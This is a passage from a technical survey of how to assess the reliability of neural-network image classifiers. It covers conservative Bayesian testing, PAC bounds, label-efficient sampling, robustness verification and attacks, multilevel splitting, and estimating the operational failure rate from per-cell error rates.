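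A full prior can also imply beliefs that nobody holds. For example, an engineer might be 90% sure that λ is below 0.0001, and a statistician might represent this with an exponential distribution because it is mathematically convenient. That distribution puts the probability that λ exceeds 0.001 at one in ten billion, while the engineer may well think it is closer to one in twenty.

Conservative Bayesian methods avoid this by asking for only a partial prior belief, such as the engineer's one statement, and assuming the worst about everything else. In this example, the worst case puts the 90% at exactly 0.0001, where a clean run does least to support a good model, and the other 10% just above 0.001, where a clean run does least to rule out a bad one. After n failure-free tests, the confidence that λ is at most 0.001 is then at least

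0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ).

This reaches 95% confidence after 830 tests, compared with 2,995 without prior knowledge. If the engineer is only 50% sure, it takes 3,270 tests, so a weak belief combined with worst-case assumptions does not reduce the number of tests needed.

The result depends on whether the 90% is justified. Littlewood and Strigini give (n + 1)/(n + 2) as the chance that a development method will succeed again if it has succeeded in all n previous uses and nothing else is known about it. Eight successes would therefore give 90%. But the eight earlier models would all have to be similar to the new one, and each would need about 30,000 failure-free tests, or long service, to establish that its λ is below 0.0001.

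*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a system-safety mailing list, defends the approach for self-driving cars. It argues that nobody would develop such a car without abundant precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to existing confidence. Dong and colleagues note that earlier work of this kind did not settle the source of the prior knowledge, and they propose to obtain it from robustness tests.

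### Guarantees from training data

Learning theory offers bounds on λ that need no separate test set. They have the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most ε", and theorists call them PAC bounds, for "probably approximately correct". A clean run of 2,995 tests provides a guarantee of this form, with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05. Getting one from the training data is harder, because the training algorithm picked the model precisely for doing well on those examples. The bound therefore has to hold for every model that the algorithm could have picked. If there are M of them and m independent training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

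error ≤ training error + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

For neural networks, M is enormous. In *DeepSample*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024) trained a small digit classifier with 6,237 parameters on 7,000 images. If each parameter takes up 32 bits, M can be as large as 2 to the power 199,584. The square-root term is then 3.14, so the theorem gives an upper bound of 314%, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Reducing the square-root term to one percentage point would take about 690 million training images.

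PAC-Bayes bounds replace ln M with a smaller quantity. The assessor chooses a distribution P over the network's parameters before seeing the data, and training produces another distribution, Q. The bound applies to the average error of networks drawn from Q:

average error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), measures how far training has moved the distribution over the network's parameters from the starting guess, P, to Q. If Q is close to P, the bound is tight, however many parameters the network has. But the bound applies to a classifier that draws new parameters from Q for each prediction, and most products use one fixed network.

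A sharper version of the bound applies when there are no training errors. Even then, certifying an average error below 0.001 from 60,000 images with 95% confidence would require a divergence of at most 51 nats (about 73 bits), which is little more than the storage for two parameters. Using part of the data to choose P reduces the divergence and can bring the bounds for small digit classifiers far below 100%, but a reliability claim of 0.001 needs a bound of at most 0.1%.

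Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues wrote in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) that practical methods for tight probabilistic guarantees were missing, and that theorists still had to use much simpler models, such as linear ones. They suggested pairing the network with a monitor that accepts an input only if it resembles inputs the network has handled well, and deriving the guarantee from the recorded data in each group of similar inputs. A monitor that rejects every input would make any network safe, so the guarantee means little without the share of inputs the monitor accepts. For an assessor who can label a few thousand images, ordinary testing is simpler and gives a much tighter result.

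### Cutting the cost of labels

Labelling test images takes far longer than running the classifier on them. At 100 frames a second, a classifier processes 29,956 images in five minutes, but a person who spends ten seconds on each label needs 83 hours. Testers often have a large stock of unlabelled images from operation, so researchers have looked for ways to choose which ones to label.

The basic idea is to pick the images on which the model is likely to be wrong more often, and to correct for this afterwards. Suppose there are N images in stock, and the tester makes n draws, each time picking image i with probability πᵢ. Let zᵢ be 1 if the model gets the image wrong and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

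λ̂ = (1 / nN) × Σ zᵢ / πᵢ,

where the sum runs over the images drawn. An image with twice the chance of selection counts half as much, so the estimate remains unbiased for the images in stock, whatever the probabilities, provided that none is zero. With πᵢ = 1/N for every image, the formula reduces to k/n.

For example, suppose a model reports low confidence on 1,000 of 10,000 images and gets 20% of these wrong. It gets 0.2% of the other 9,000 wrong, so λ is 2.18%. With 200 labels chosen evenly from all the images, the standard error is 1.03 percentage points. If half of the 200 labels go to low-confidence images instead, the standard error falls to 0.58 points, and 64 labels split this way would be enough to match the precision of the even sample. The uneven sample of 200 also gives developers about 20 mistakes to study, compared with four from the even sample.

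The estimate's weakness is its sensitivity to mistakes on high-confidence images. Each one adds 0.9 points to the estimate, while a mistake on a low-confidence image adds 0.1. The estimate tends to be slightly low in the 82% of samples with no high-confidence mistakes, and it rises sharply in the rest.

The published methods differ mainly in how they choose images. Li and colleagues proposed two methods in 2019. One groups the images by the network's confidence. The other, cross-entropy sampling, searches for a small set of images on which the network's neurons behave as they do on the full set. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) introduced DeepEST, which combines random sampling with a search for clusters of suspicious images.

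Guerriero and colleagues compared eight methods on nine image classifiers and two networks that predict steering angles, with 30 repetitions each. With 200 labels on handwritten digits, DeepEST guided by confidence found 80.5 mistakes on average, while plain random sampling found 14.6. The benefits over random sampling were much smaller for estimating accuracy. Most methods did about equally well, but DeepEST was worse, and a two-stage method was sometimes badly wrong because the network had made mistakes with high confidence. Sampling within groups was among the best three methods in 22 of 24 comparisons, plain random sampling in 12, and cross-entropy sampling in none. The study compares methods at fixed numbers of labels and doesn't report the percentage of labels saved, but these results suggest that an assessor who only wants λ should not expect to save many.

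The classifiers in this comparison also had error rates between 5% and 43%. At the error rates that matter for reliability, most small samples contain no mistakes, and uneven sampling can then loosen the bound on the failure rate. In the example, if 200 evenly sampled tests find no mistakes, the assessor can be 95% confident that λ is below 1.5%. If 100 of those tests instead use low-confidence images, only 100 remain for the other 9,000 images, and the bound rises to 2.7%. To get a tighter bound, the assessor has to trust the model's confidence, which is part of what the test should check.

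Another way to reduce human labelling is to have software judge the network's answers. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2023), in *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy*, tried this on batches of 1,000 digits and then swapped the labels of 2 and 7, which cut the true accuracy from 86% to 70%. An automatic checker that relied on the network and its training data still estimated 86.8%. A second checker, which also used outside knowledge about which digits could appear on which form, estimated 67.8%. DeepEST came closest with 71.3%, but needed human labels for 500 of the 1,000 images.

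### Inputs near the tested ones

These methods use only whether the model got each test input right. Suppose two classifiers pass the same 2,995 tests and are then run on 100 slightly noisy copies of each image. One labels every copy correctly, and the other gets 3% of them wrong. The binomial formula still gives both the same bound, because it uses only the results on the original images. Dong and colleagues make this criticism of the sampling methods of Li and Guerriero, and consider a reliability estimate unconvincing without robustness evidence, since neural networks are notoriously sensitive to small changes. Using the copies also requires no new labelling if the noise is too slight to change what the image shows, because each copy keeps the original's label.

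## Measuring robustness around a single input

Testing a classifier on slightly altered copies of an image requires a rule for which copies to include. Researchers usually include every image within a fixed distance of the original, a set they call a norm ball. The most common measure is the L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any one pixel. If brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), an L∞ norm ball of radius 0.1 contains every image in which each pixel is within 0.1 of its original brightness. Each pixel can vary independently, so this ball is a cube with one dimension per pixel.

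Adversarial examples, images in the ball that change the model's answer but not the true label, are easy to find for ordinary classifiers. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, trained a network that labelled 93.8% of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. When they searched for mistakes within a radius of 0.031, about 8 of the 255 steps of brightness, its accuracy fell to zero. On MNIST digits, with a radius of 0.1, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 59.8%.

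An assessor can ask whether a ball contains any adversarial example, how far away the nearest one is, or what share of the ball the model gets wrong. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, adds a question that matters mainly for training, namely which image in the ball produces the highest loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Existence, distance and loss all describe the worst case. The share describes what happens under random changes, and researchers report it as probabilistic robustness:

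PR(x) = P(f(x + δ) = f(x)).

Here f is the model and δ is a random change to the image x. The "share" is, strictly speaking, a probability, and it depends on the distribution the assessor chooses for δ. Most studies treat every image in the ball as equally likely.

The table shows what the results of each method guarantee.

| Method | If it finds an adversarial example | If it finds none |
|---|---|---|
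| Formal verification | One exists | None exists if the tool completes a proof; otherwise nothing follows |
| Attack | One exists, and the nearest is no farther away than this one | Nothing follows |
| Sampling | One exists, and the results give an estimate of the share | The share is probably small, but may not be zero |

### Proving that there are no mistakes

A verifier tries to prove that the model's margin stays positive throughout the ball. The margin is the score the model gives the right label minus the highest score it gives any other label, so a margin of zero or less counts as a mistake.

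One approach is constraint solving. Many networks consist of neurons that add up weighted inputs and replace any negative total with zero. Once the set of neurons that output zero is fixed, the rest of the network is linear arithmetic. A solver takes the network as a list of constraints, along with the constraint that the margin is at most zero, and searches the ball for an image that satisfies them all. If none exists, the model is robust in that ball. But k neurons whose totals could be either negative or positive produce up to 2ᵏ cases, and the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large network.

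Calculating bounds on the margin takes less computation. Suppose a tiny network has one input x, which lies between 4 and 6, and two neurons, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x − 5). Its margin is a − 4.5b. Since a is at least 4 and b is at most 1, interval arithmetic gives a margin of at least 4 − 4.5 = −0.5. This bound is too loose to show that the margin is always positive, because it combines the lowest a, at x = 4, with the highest b, at x = 6. The lowest actual margin is 1.5.

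Linear bounds are tighter because they preserve each neuron's dependence on x. Over this range, b never rises above the line (x − 4)/2, so the margin is at least x − 2.25(x − 4) = 9 − 1.25x, which is never below 1.5. This completes the proof. Splitting the range at x = 5 also works, because interval arithmetic then gives a margin of at least 4 in the lower half and 0.5 in the upper half.

In deep networks the bounds get looser with every layer, so the best tools combine linear bounds with repeated splitting. One of these, α,β-CROWN, won the 2026 edition of an annual competition for verifiers. The runner-up was a verifier that its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 sets of problems for 2025. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues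 (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 problems in total.

The largest image classifier in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 input values. It appeared in only 18 problems, with an average time limit of 20 minutes each. Two CIFAR-100 networks with a few million parameters appeared in 200 problems, with a limit of about 100 seconds each. A tool can run out of time or return "unknown", so verifiers can't always settle problems on networks of these sizes. Even if 100 seconds were always enough, checking the balls around 10,000 test images one after another would take over eleven days.

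Some tools also give answers without proving them. SobolBox, one of the 2026 entrants, looks for violations by sampling and optimisation, and may report that a property holds when it has found none. Its developer calls such answers high-confidence but unsound. Rounding is a subtler problem, since many verifiers' proofs apply to exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it lies exactly within the limits and causes the failure in a reference program. Ladner and colleagues admit that this rule does not settle cases very close to the boundary.

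If a verifier can prove only a smaller ball safe, we learn very little about the larger one. Dong and colleagues suggest using the proven proportion of a region as a conservative estimate of the model's error rate there. They must mean one minus that proportion, since the model makes no mistakes in the proven part. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, a ball with 99% of the radius has only 0.99⁷⁸⁴, or about 0.04%, of the volume, so proving it safe would still give a conservative error rate of 99.96% for the larger ball.

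### Searching for mistakes

An attack looks for an adversarial example but doesn't try to prove that none exists. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss. It moves every pixel a short step in the direction that raises the loss, brings back any pixel that has left the ball, and repeats. Yang and colleagues used ten steps, each a fifth of the radius. Another attack, DeepFool, looks for the nearest mistake. It treats the model as linear around the current image, moves to where the linear model's answer would change, and repeats until the actual model's answer changes.

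An attack may fail because its search got stuck. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that estimated a lower limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The estimate was often higher than a known upper limit on the same distance.

### Why plain sampling fails for rare mistakes

An assessor can estimate the share of mistakes by drawing random images from the ball and counting how many the model gets wrong. This works for any model, but the share can be tiny even when an adversarial example is close, because random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out.

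Suppose a 784-pixel classifier is linear, and changing any one pixel by ε changes its margin by w. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction lowers the margin by 784w. Uniform random changes of up to ε per pixel alter the margin with a standard deviation of only √(784/3) × w, or about 16w. If the margin starts at 97w, random noise causes a mistake only when it lowers the margin by about six standard deviations, which happens roughly once in a billion draws. An attacker can cause the same mistake by moving each pixel by 97/784 of ε, or about an eighth of ε.

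If a network misclassifies a share of 10⁻⁹ of the images around an original, a million random samples have a 0.1% chance of including a mistake. It takes three billion samples to have a 95% chance of seeing one, and about 96 billion to estimate the share to within 20%. Webb and colleagues needed about an hour to run five million samples through a CIFAR-100 network with two million parameters. At that speed, testing a single original image would take 25 days with three billion samples and more than two years with 96 billion.

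### Multilevel splitting

Webb and colleagues solve this by adapting a technique called adaptive multilevel splitting, whose basic idea dates from 1951. It expresses one tiny probability as a product of larger ones. With the settings they used in their first experiment, and all images in the ball equally likely, it works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 random images from the ball and calculate the model's margin on each.
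2. Find the level L₁ that separates the lowest 10% of margins from the rest. The probability that a random image has a margin of L₁ or less is then about 0.1.
3. Discard the other 90% of the images, and copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Give each copy 1,000 small random moves, rejecting any that would take it out of the ball or raise its margin above L₁. The copies spread out over the part of the ball where the margin is at most L₁.
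5. Find the lowest 10% of the new margins, which gives a lower level L₂, and continue in the same way. When the next level would be zero or less, set it to zero and count the share of images at or below it.

If the model makes a mistake on an image, the image's margin must also lie below every earlier level. The probability of a mistake is therefore

P(mistake) = P(margin ≤ L₁) × P(margin ≤ L₂, given margin ≤ L₁) × … × P(margin ≤ 0, given margin ≤ the last level above zero).

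A probability of 10⁻⁹ is split into nine factors of 0.1, and 10,000 images are enough to estimate each one. If the random moves make the copies practically independent, each factor has a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × 10,000) = 0.0009. These add up to 0.0081 for the nine factors, so the final estimate has a standard error of about 9%. The estimate requires eight rounds of moves, or at most 80 million runs of the model. Plain sampling would need about 123 billion runs for the same precision.

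When mistakes are common, plain sampling needs fewer runs than splitting. If the share of mistakes is one in a thousand, splitting with these settings takes about 20 million runs, while plain sampling reaches the same precision with 370,000. Splitting needs fewer runs only when the share is below roughly one in 100,000.

Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, using 500 properties that exact methods could check. The network could violate 172 of them. Splitting found violations of all 172, usually in about three seconds per property. Plain sampling took three minutes per property, with ten billion samples each time, and missed the eight properties with the rarest violations. Both methods correctly estimated zero for the other 328.

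When a ball contains no mistakes, the margin never reaches zero and the basic procedure would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it and return zero when the running product falls below a chosen threshold, which was e⁻²⁵⁰ (about 10⁻¹⁰⁹) in one experiment. A zero doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists, because the copies move towards lower margins and can miss a small pocket of mistakes surrounded by high margins. The procedure also needs more moves to reach comparable accuracy on larger inputs, as it did on CIFAR-10 images, which have about four times as many input values as MNIST digits.

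Zhao lists 15 papers on estimating probabilistic robustness and related measures. One makes the estimation more efficient by replacing the random moves with a sampler that uses the model's gradients. Others return to plain sampling and add Hoeffding or Chernoff bounds, which give a guaranteed level of confidence but still require many samples when mistakes are rare.

### Comparing answers with the true label

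Probabilistic robustness as defined above compares the model's labels with its label for the original image, so the classifier that labels every image "dog" gets a perfect score. Dong and colleagues therefore use astuteness, the probability that the model gives the *true* label to a random image from the ball. Unastuteness, or the local error rate, is one minus astuteness. If a test set has equal numbers of ten kinds of animal, the "dog" classifier has an astuteness of 1 on dogs and 0 on the other nine kinds, so its average is 0.1. An assessor can also use local error rates directly in an estimate of λ, weighting each by how often such inputs occur.

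Yang and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a classifier is astute at an image only if it gives the true label throughout the ball around it. Checking either definition requires knowing the true label of every image in the ball, but annotators have labelled only the original.

Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by using r-separation. A dataset is r-separated if any two images with different labels are at least 2r apart. Balls of radius r around an image of a cat and an image of a dog can then meet only at their edges, so an assessor can give every image in a ball the label of its centre without contradiction. The table shows their measurements for four image collections, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which contains larger photographs. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

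| Dataset | Usual test radius ε | Smallest distance between classes (2r) | r | r as a multiple of ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 18 |

Yang and colleagues describe the separation as three to seven times the usual radius, which is the ratio of 2r to ε for the first three datasets. Dong and colleagues give the same range for the ratio of r to ε, which makes the safety gap look twice as large as it is. This does not affect their experiments, because the radii they use, 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10, are both below the correct r.

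The measured distances come from finite datasets, and adding images can only reduce the minimum. Yang and colleagues left out three of the 73,257 SVHN images, including a duplicate with conflicting labels, to get the figure in the table. Classes can be much less clearly separated in other kinds of data. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) measured 13 datasets and found that five contained examples with very similar features but different labels.

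The method also assumes, without showing it, that people would still see the original object in every image inside the ball. If a cat image and a dog image are 2r apart, the image halfway between them is r from both, and the measurements don't show what a person would call it. The assumption is plausible for random noise, which rarely looks like anything, but less plausible when every pixel of a digit changes by 0.3 and the changes form a faint stroke. An assessor can check it by showing people a sample of the altered images, especially those the model gets wrong.

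Accuracy and robustness need not conflict when classes are separated. Suppose a classifier gives each image the label of the class with the nearest member. An image starts at distance zero from its own class and at least 2r from every other. A change smaller than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so its label stays correct. Trained networks are far from this ideal. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the main experiments of Yang and colleagues classified 84.7% of test images correctly, and 52.3% under attack.

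### Three methods on the same image

Dong and colleagues compared splitting, DeepFool and a verifier called ERAN on one selected image each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset they tested an ordinary network and one trained on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training.

| Network | Radius of ball | Local error rate from splitting | Smallest change found by DeepFool | Verified by ERAN? |
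|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.3 | 5.85 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.3151 | No |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.3 | 1.93 × 10⁻²² | 0.7912 | No |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.1 | 0.4177 | 0.0189 | No |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.1 | 1.92 × 10⁻²² | 0.2145 | No |

The methods agree that the ordinary CIFAR-10 network is not robust. It misclassifies 42% of the ball, and DeepFool finds an error at less than a fifth of the radius. ERAN cannot prove that the network is robust throughout the ball because these errors exist.

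On the ordinary MNIST network, splitting found adversarial examples inside the ball, while the nearest one that DeepFool found was just outside. Someone relying on DeepFool would therefore have wrongly concluded that the ball was safe. However, these examples are so rare that drawing 100 random images from the ball every second would take over 500 million years, on average, to produce one.

The results for the two networks with adversarial training are probably not very informative. Both error rates are within 1% of e⁻⁵⁰, which suggests that the procedure stopped at a threshold without finding any mistake. In that case, no method found an adversarial example in either ball, and ERAN's "no" may only mean that its bounds were too loose. The comparison covers too few images to rank the methods, but it shows that "unverified" can describe both a model that fails on 42% of the ball and one that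 may never fail there.

### Worst case or probability?

Webb and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no answer is not very useful for a component like a vehicle's object classifier, which will almost certainly have some adversarial examples. The manufacturer needs to know how common they are, and most applications can accept a small risk. Zhao adds that worst-case evaluation is often unnecessary for large models that nobody is attacking.

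Worst-case measures are most useful when someone is attacking the system. In the linear example above, random noise causes one mistake in a billion, but an attacker can cause one at will with an eighth of the permitted change. Webb and colleagues accept that the distance to the nearest adversarial example may matter more in such situations. Accidental changes can also be less random than the calculations assume. A scratch on a lens alters every frame in the same way, so if it causes mistakes, they will continue until someone replaces the lens.

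The probabilistic measure is the right one for estimating λ, because λ is itself a probability. A worst-case proof is still valuable when a verifier can provide one, because it shows that the local error rate is zero for every possible distribution of changes within the ball, provided the answer on the original image is correct. Neither measure covers larger changes that leave the correct label unchanged. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees can alter many pixels by far more than 0.1, and Yang and colleagues note that norm balls cover only a small part of the possible attacks. Zhao's guide includes two methods that estimate robustness to changes such as rotation, although they too need a distribution for the angles.

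That distribution is the weakest part of the probabilistic approach, since real sensor noise is rarely uniform. It may be stronger in dark areas, and motion blur depends on speed. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes taking the lowest robustness over a set of possible distributions. For example, if a model gets 1% of images wrong under uniform noise and 8% under noise concentrated in dark areas, and the camera might produce either, the assessor would report a robustness of 92%. The paper proves that this measure lies between worst-case and ordinary probabilistic robustness, as long as the set includes the distribution used to calculate ordinary probabilistic robustness. If the set contains every distribution in the ball, one of them always produces the worst adversarial example, so the measure equals worst-case robustness.

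The estimator searches for the most harmful distribution among mixtures of bell curves. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, it gave lower robustness estimates than those based on the distributions researchers usually assume. These estimates are more cautious, but they are not guaranteed minimums because the search can miss a worse distribution. The assessor still has to decide which distributions are realistic. If the set is too broad, the result is hardly different from that of a worst-case test.

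The choice between the two kinds of robustness matters less for developers. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods using 229 models and seven datasets. Adversarial training, which aims at the worst case, usually improved probabilistic robustness too, often by more than methods designed for that purpose. Those methods did not usually improve worst-case robustness. But adversarial training also reduced accuracy on unaltered images and widened the gap between performance on training and test data. Unaltered images also count towards λ, so a more robust model can still be less reliable.

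A more recent method is designed to make adversarial training less extreme. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) derive a lower bound on probabilistic robustness and train networks to increase it. In practice, they generate several adversarial examples for each image and weight each in proportion to e^(−c × loss), where c is a positive constant. With c = 1 and losses of 1, 2 and 5, the weights are about 72%, 27% and 1%, whereas ordinary adversarial training on the same examples would weight them equally. The network therefore learns less from the examples with the highest loss, and in their experiments this consistently improved probabilistic robustness.

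## Combining local robustness with the operational profile

A local error rate describes the area around a single input, while λ covers all the inputs the component will meet in use. Zhao and colleagues connect the two by dividing the input space into small cells. They estimate the model's error rate in each cell, multiply it by the probability that the next input will fall there, and add up the results. Dong and colleagues extended the method a year later and discussed its assumptions in more detail. The method needs only a trained model's outputs, so it works for any kind of classifier.

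Software testers have long divided inputs into groups and tested each group separately, but their groups are usually few and broad. These cells are meant to be small enough that every input in a cell has the same true label. An assessor who knows that label can test the model on thousands of inputs from the cell without labelling each one.

### The sum over cells

λ is the integral of I(x) Op(x) over the input space, where I(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. If m cells cover the space without overlapping, the integral is the sum of m smaller integrals, one for each cell. Write Opᵢ for the probability that the next input falls in cell i, which is the integral of Op(x) over that cell. Multiplying and dividing each term by Opᵢ gives

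λ = Σ Opᵢ × ∫ I(x) (Op(x) / Opᵢ) dx,

where each integral runs over cell i. The ratio Op(x)/Opᵢ is the density of an input that we already know to be in the cell. The integral is therefore the probability of a mistake given that the input is in cell i, or λᵢ for short, and

λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ.

This is the law of total probability, so it is exact and holds for cells of any size or shape. The method needs assumptions only to estimate Opᵢ and λᵢ.

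Suppose there are only four cells:

| Cell | Probability Opᵢ | Error rate λᵢ | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.0030 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.0030 |
| D | 0.05 | 1 | 0.0500 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0565 |

The model fails on every input in cell D, which accounts for 88% of λ although only one input in twenty falls there. Dong and colleagues compare λ with the average cell unastuteness (ACU), which counts all cells equally:

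ACU = (1/m) × Σ λᵢ.

Here the ACU is 1.031/4, or about 0.258, more than four times λ, because it treats cell D as a quarter of all use. The two measures are equal when every cell is equally likely.

### Dividing the space

Zhao and colleagues demonstrate the method on a problem from a 2021 Siemens competition for students. An assessor chooses a region S of the unit square and a probability distribution, then draws points from it. Points inside S are red and all others are green. The contestants get a sample of labelled points, train a classifier, and have to justify an upper limit on the probability that it mislabels the next point. Siemens suggests that a limit of 0.001 or lower might be enough for some safety-related uses. The competition received 32 entries, but no contestant could justify a limit that low.

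The cells have to be small enough for each to have a single true label. This relies on r-separation, the property that inputs with different true labels are at least 2r apart. *Reliability Assessment For DL Classifiers & An Assurance Framework for LES* (Zhao, 2021) reduces the requirement to a rule that the cell size must be smaller than r. For the Siemens points, Zhao and colleagues estimated r at 0.004013 by measuring the distances between points with different labels, so their 62,500 cells, with sides of 0.004, are just small enough.

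At this step, Dong and colleagues assume that every real classification problem has some distance within which the true label is stable, and that the available data are enough to estimate it. They also assume that all inputs in a cell smaller than this distance share one true label.

The Siemens problem is difficult for both. Every point of the square is either in S or outside it, so the red and green regions share a border, and points on opposite sides can be arbitrarily close together. The true separation is therefore zero unless the chosen distribution leaves an empty strip along the border.

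The sample will still show a gap because it is finite. If the border is a straight line parallel to one side and n points are spread evenly over the square, the expected number of red–green pairs within a distance d is about n²d³. The smallest distance between a red and a green point is typically about 0.009 with 1,000 points and 0.002 with 10,000. About 3,300 points would give the measured 0.004. We therefore can't determine from such a measurement whether the classes are separate or touching.

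Dong and colleagues reply that a stable distance should exist wherever the inputs have a physical meaning, though they accept that it is hard to estimate. They suggest measuring it again as labelled data arrive from operation, and redividing the space if it has changed significantly. That should work if there is a gap between the classes. If the classes touch, the estimate will keep falling as data are added. In the straight-border example, ten times as much data divides the smallest distance by 4.6 and multiplies the number of cells by about 21, so the share of cells that contain a labelled point falls by more than half.

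A touching border has a limited effect in two dimensions because it passes through few cells. A straight border parallel to a side crosses 250 of the 62,500 cells, or 0.4%. But the error rates considered here are of the same size, so even these few cells can matter.

### The probability of each cell

The assessor next estimates Opᵢ and its variance from recorded inputs, using kernel density estimation and resampling. This assumes that the recorded inputs represent those the component will receive in operation, which they often do not.

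As with the two classes earlier, an error in the profile affects λ only if it shifts probability between cells with different error rates. In the four-cell example, moving one percentage point of probability from cell A to cell D raises λ from 0.0565 to 0.0665, while moving it from A to B changes λ by only 0.00009.

### The error rate of each cell

To find λᵢ, the assessor draws random inputs from the cell, runs the model on them, and counts the answers that differ from the true label. The source of the true label depends on what the data show about the cell.

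| Type of cell | Labelled points it contains | True label used | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | One or more, all with the same label | The label of those points | Share of random inputs that get another label |
| Empty | None | The model's most common answer in the cell | Share of random inputs that get another answer |
| Cross-boundary | Points with different labels | None | Set to 1 |

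Setting the rate to 1 for cross-boundary cells is deliberately pessimistic. Dong and colleagues expect such cells to be very rare if the estimate of r is good. If cells are smaller than the shortest distance between differently labelled points, the data used to measure that distance can't contain any cross-boundary cells. They appear only when new labelled points arrive, but they could then raise λ substantially. If new data revealed all 250 cells along a straight border and the profile were flat, they would add 0.004 to λ, even for a perfect model.

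Most of the cells are empty. Even 10,000 points, each in a different cell, would leave 84% of the 62,500 cells without a label. Dong and colleagues therefore use the model's most common answer in a cell as its label. They assume that the model outperforms random guessing in every cell, and that its most common answer is therefore the true one.

With two labels, the vote is correct when the model is right on more than half of the cell. If the model is wrong on a share q > 1/2 of the cell, the vote picks the wrong label and the method records an error rate of 1 − q, so a cell where the model is always wrong gets an error rate of zero. If cell D in the example were empty, the method would record 0 for it instead of 1, and λ would be 0.0065, almost nine times too low.

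With more than two labels, beating a random classifier does not guarantee that the vote picks the true label. Suppose there are ten labels, and the model is right on 30% of a cell and gives the same wrong label on the other 70%. It is three times as accurate as random guessing, but the vote picks the wrong label, so the recorded error rate is 30% instead of 70%. The assumption should be the much stronger one that the true label is the model's most common answer in every cell.

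The error rate recorded for an empty cell depends only on whether the model's answer changes within the cell, not on the true label. Suppose a model for the Siemens points divides the square with one straight line parallel to a side. The line crosses 250 cells, and in each of them the vote goes to the larger part. The smaller part is a quarter of the cell on average, so if the cells are empty they add 250 × 0.25 / 62,500 = 0.001 to the ACU. They would add the same amount even if the line was far from the correct position.

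Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong if there are "failure regions" where the model performs worse than random labelling. They reply that an assessor would then need a new way to detect such regions, or would have to pay people to label more inputs. They also argue that mistakes within an empty cell should be fairly rare when the model is good overall. But good overall performance is weak evidence about the empty cells, because they lie in the gaps between training points, where a model is most likely to be wrong. Having people label a random sample of empty cells, drawn in proportion to their probability, would at least show how often the vote is wrong.

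Smaller cells would make this problem worse. Halving the side of each cell halves the share of cells that a straight border crosses, so it is safer to assume that each cell has a single label. But it also creates four times as many cells for the same number of labelled points, so more cells have to be labelled by the model's own vote.

To draw the random inputs, Dong and colleagues assume that inputs are spread uniformly within a cell. They reason that inputs so close together differ only by noise, which a uniform distribution can represent. They accept that natural variations such as lighting may follow another distribution, and that a safety argument would have to justify the choice. The assumption seems harmless for the Siemens points, because their fitted profile hardly varies inside a cell. It is more doubtful for images, because a change in the light alters all the pixels together,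 while uniform noise alters each one separately.

For the two-dimensional data, Zhao and colleagues used plain random sampling. If a share p of n samples is wrong, the estimate of λᵢ is p and its variance is p(1 − p)/(n − 1). When no samples are wrong, both figures are zero. This is overconfident for a single cell, since a true error rate of 3% could still produce 100 samples with no mistakes. Over thousands of cells, the errors in the variance cancel out because the formula is right on average. Where mistakes are rare, the assessor can use multilevel splitting instead without changing the rest of the method.

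A formal verifier can also give an upper limit on a cell's error rate. Under the uniform assumption, this limit is one minus the share of the cell that the verifier proves safe. The limit is far too loose for images with hundreds of pixels, but it can be useful in two dimensions. For example, if the verifier proves that a central square with 90% of the cell's side length is safe, it has covered 81% of the cell's area, so the error rate is at most 19%.

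### Adding up the estimates

The estimate of λ is the sum of the products of the estimates:

E[λ] = Σ E[Opᵢ] E[λᵢ].

Each factor is uncertain, and the standard formula for the variance of a product of independent quantities gives

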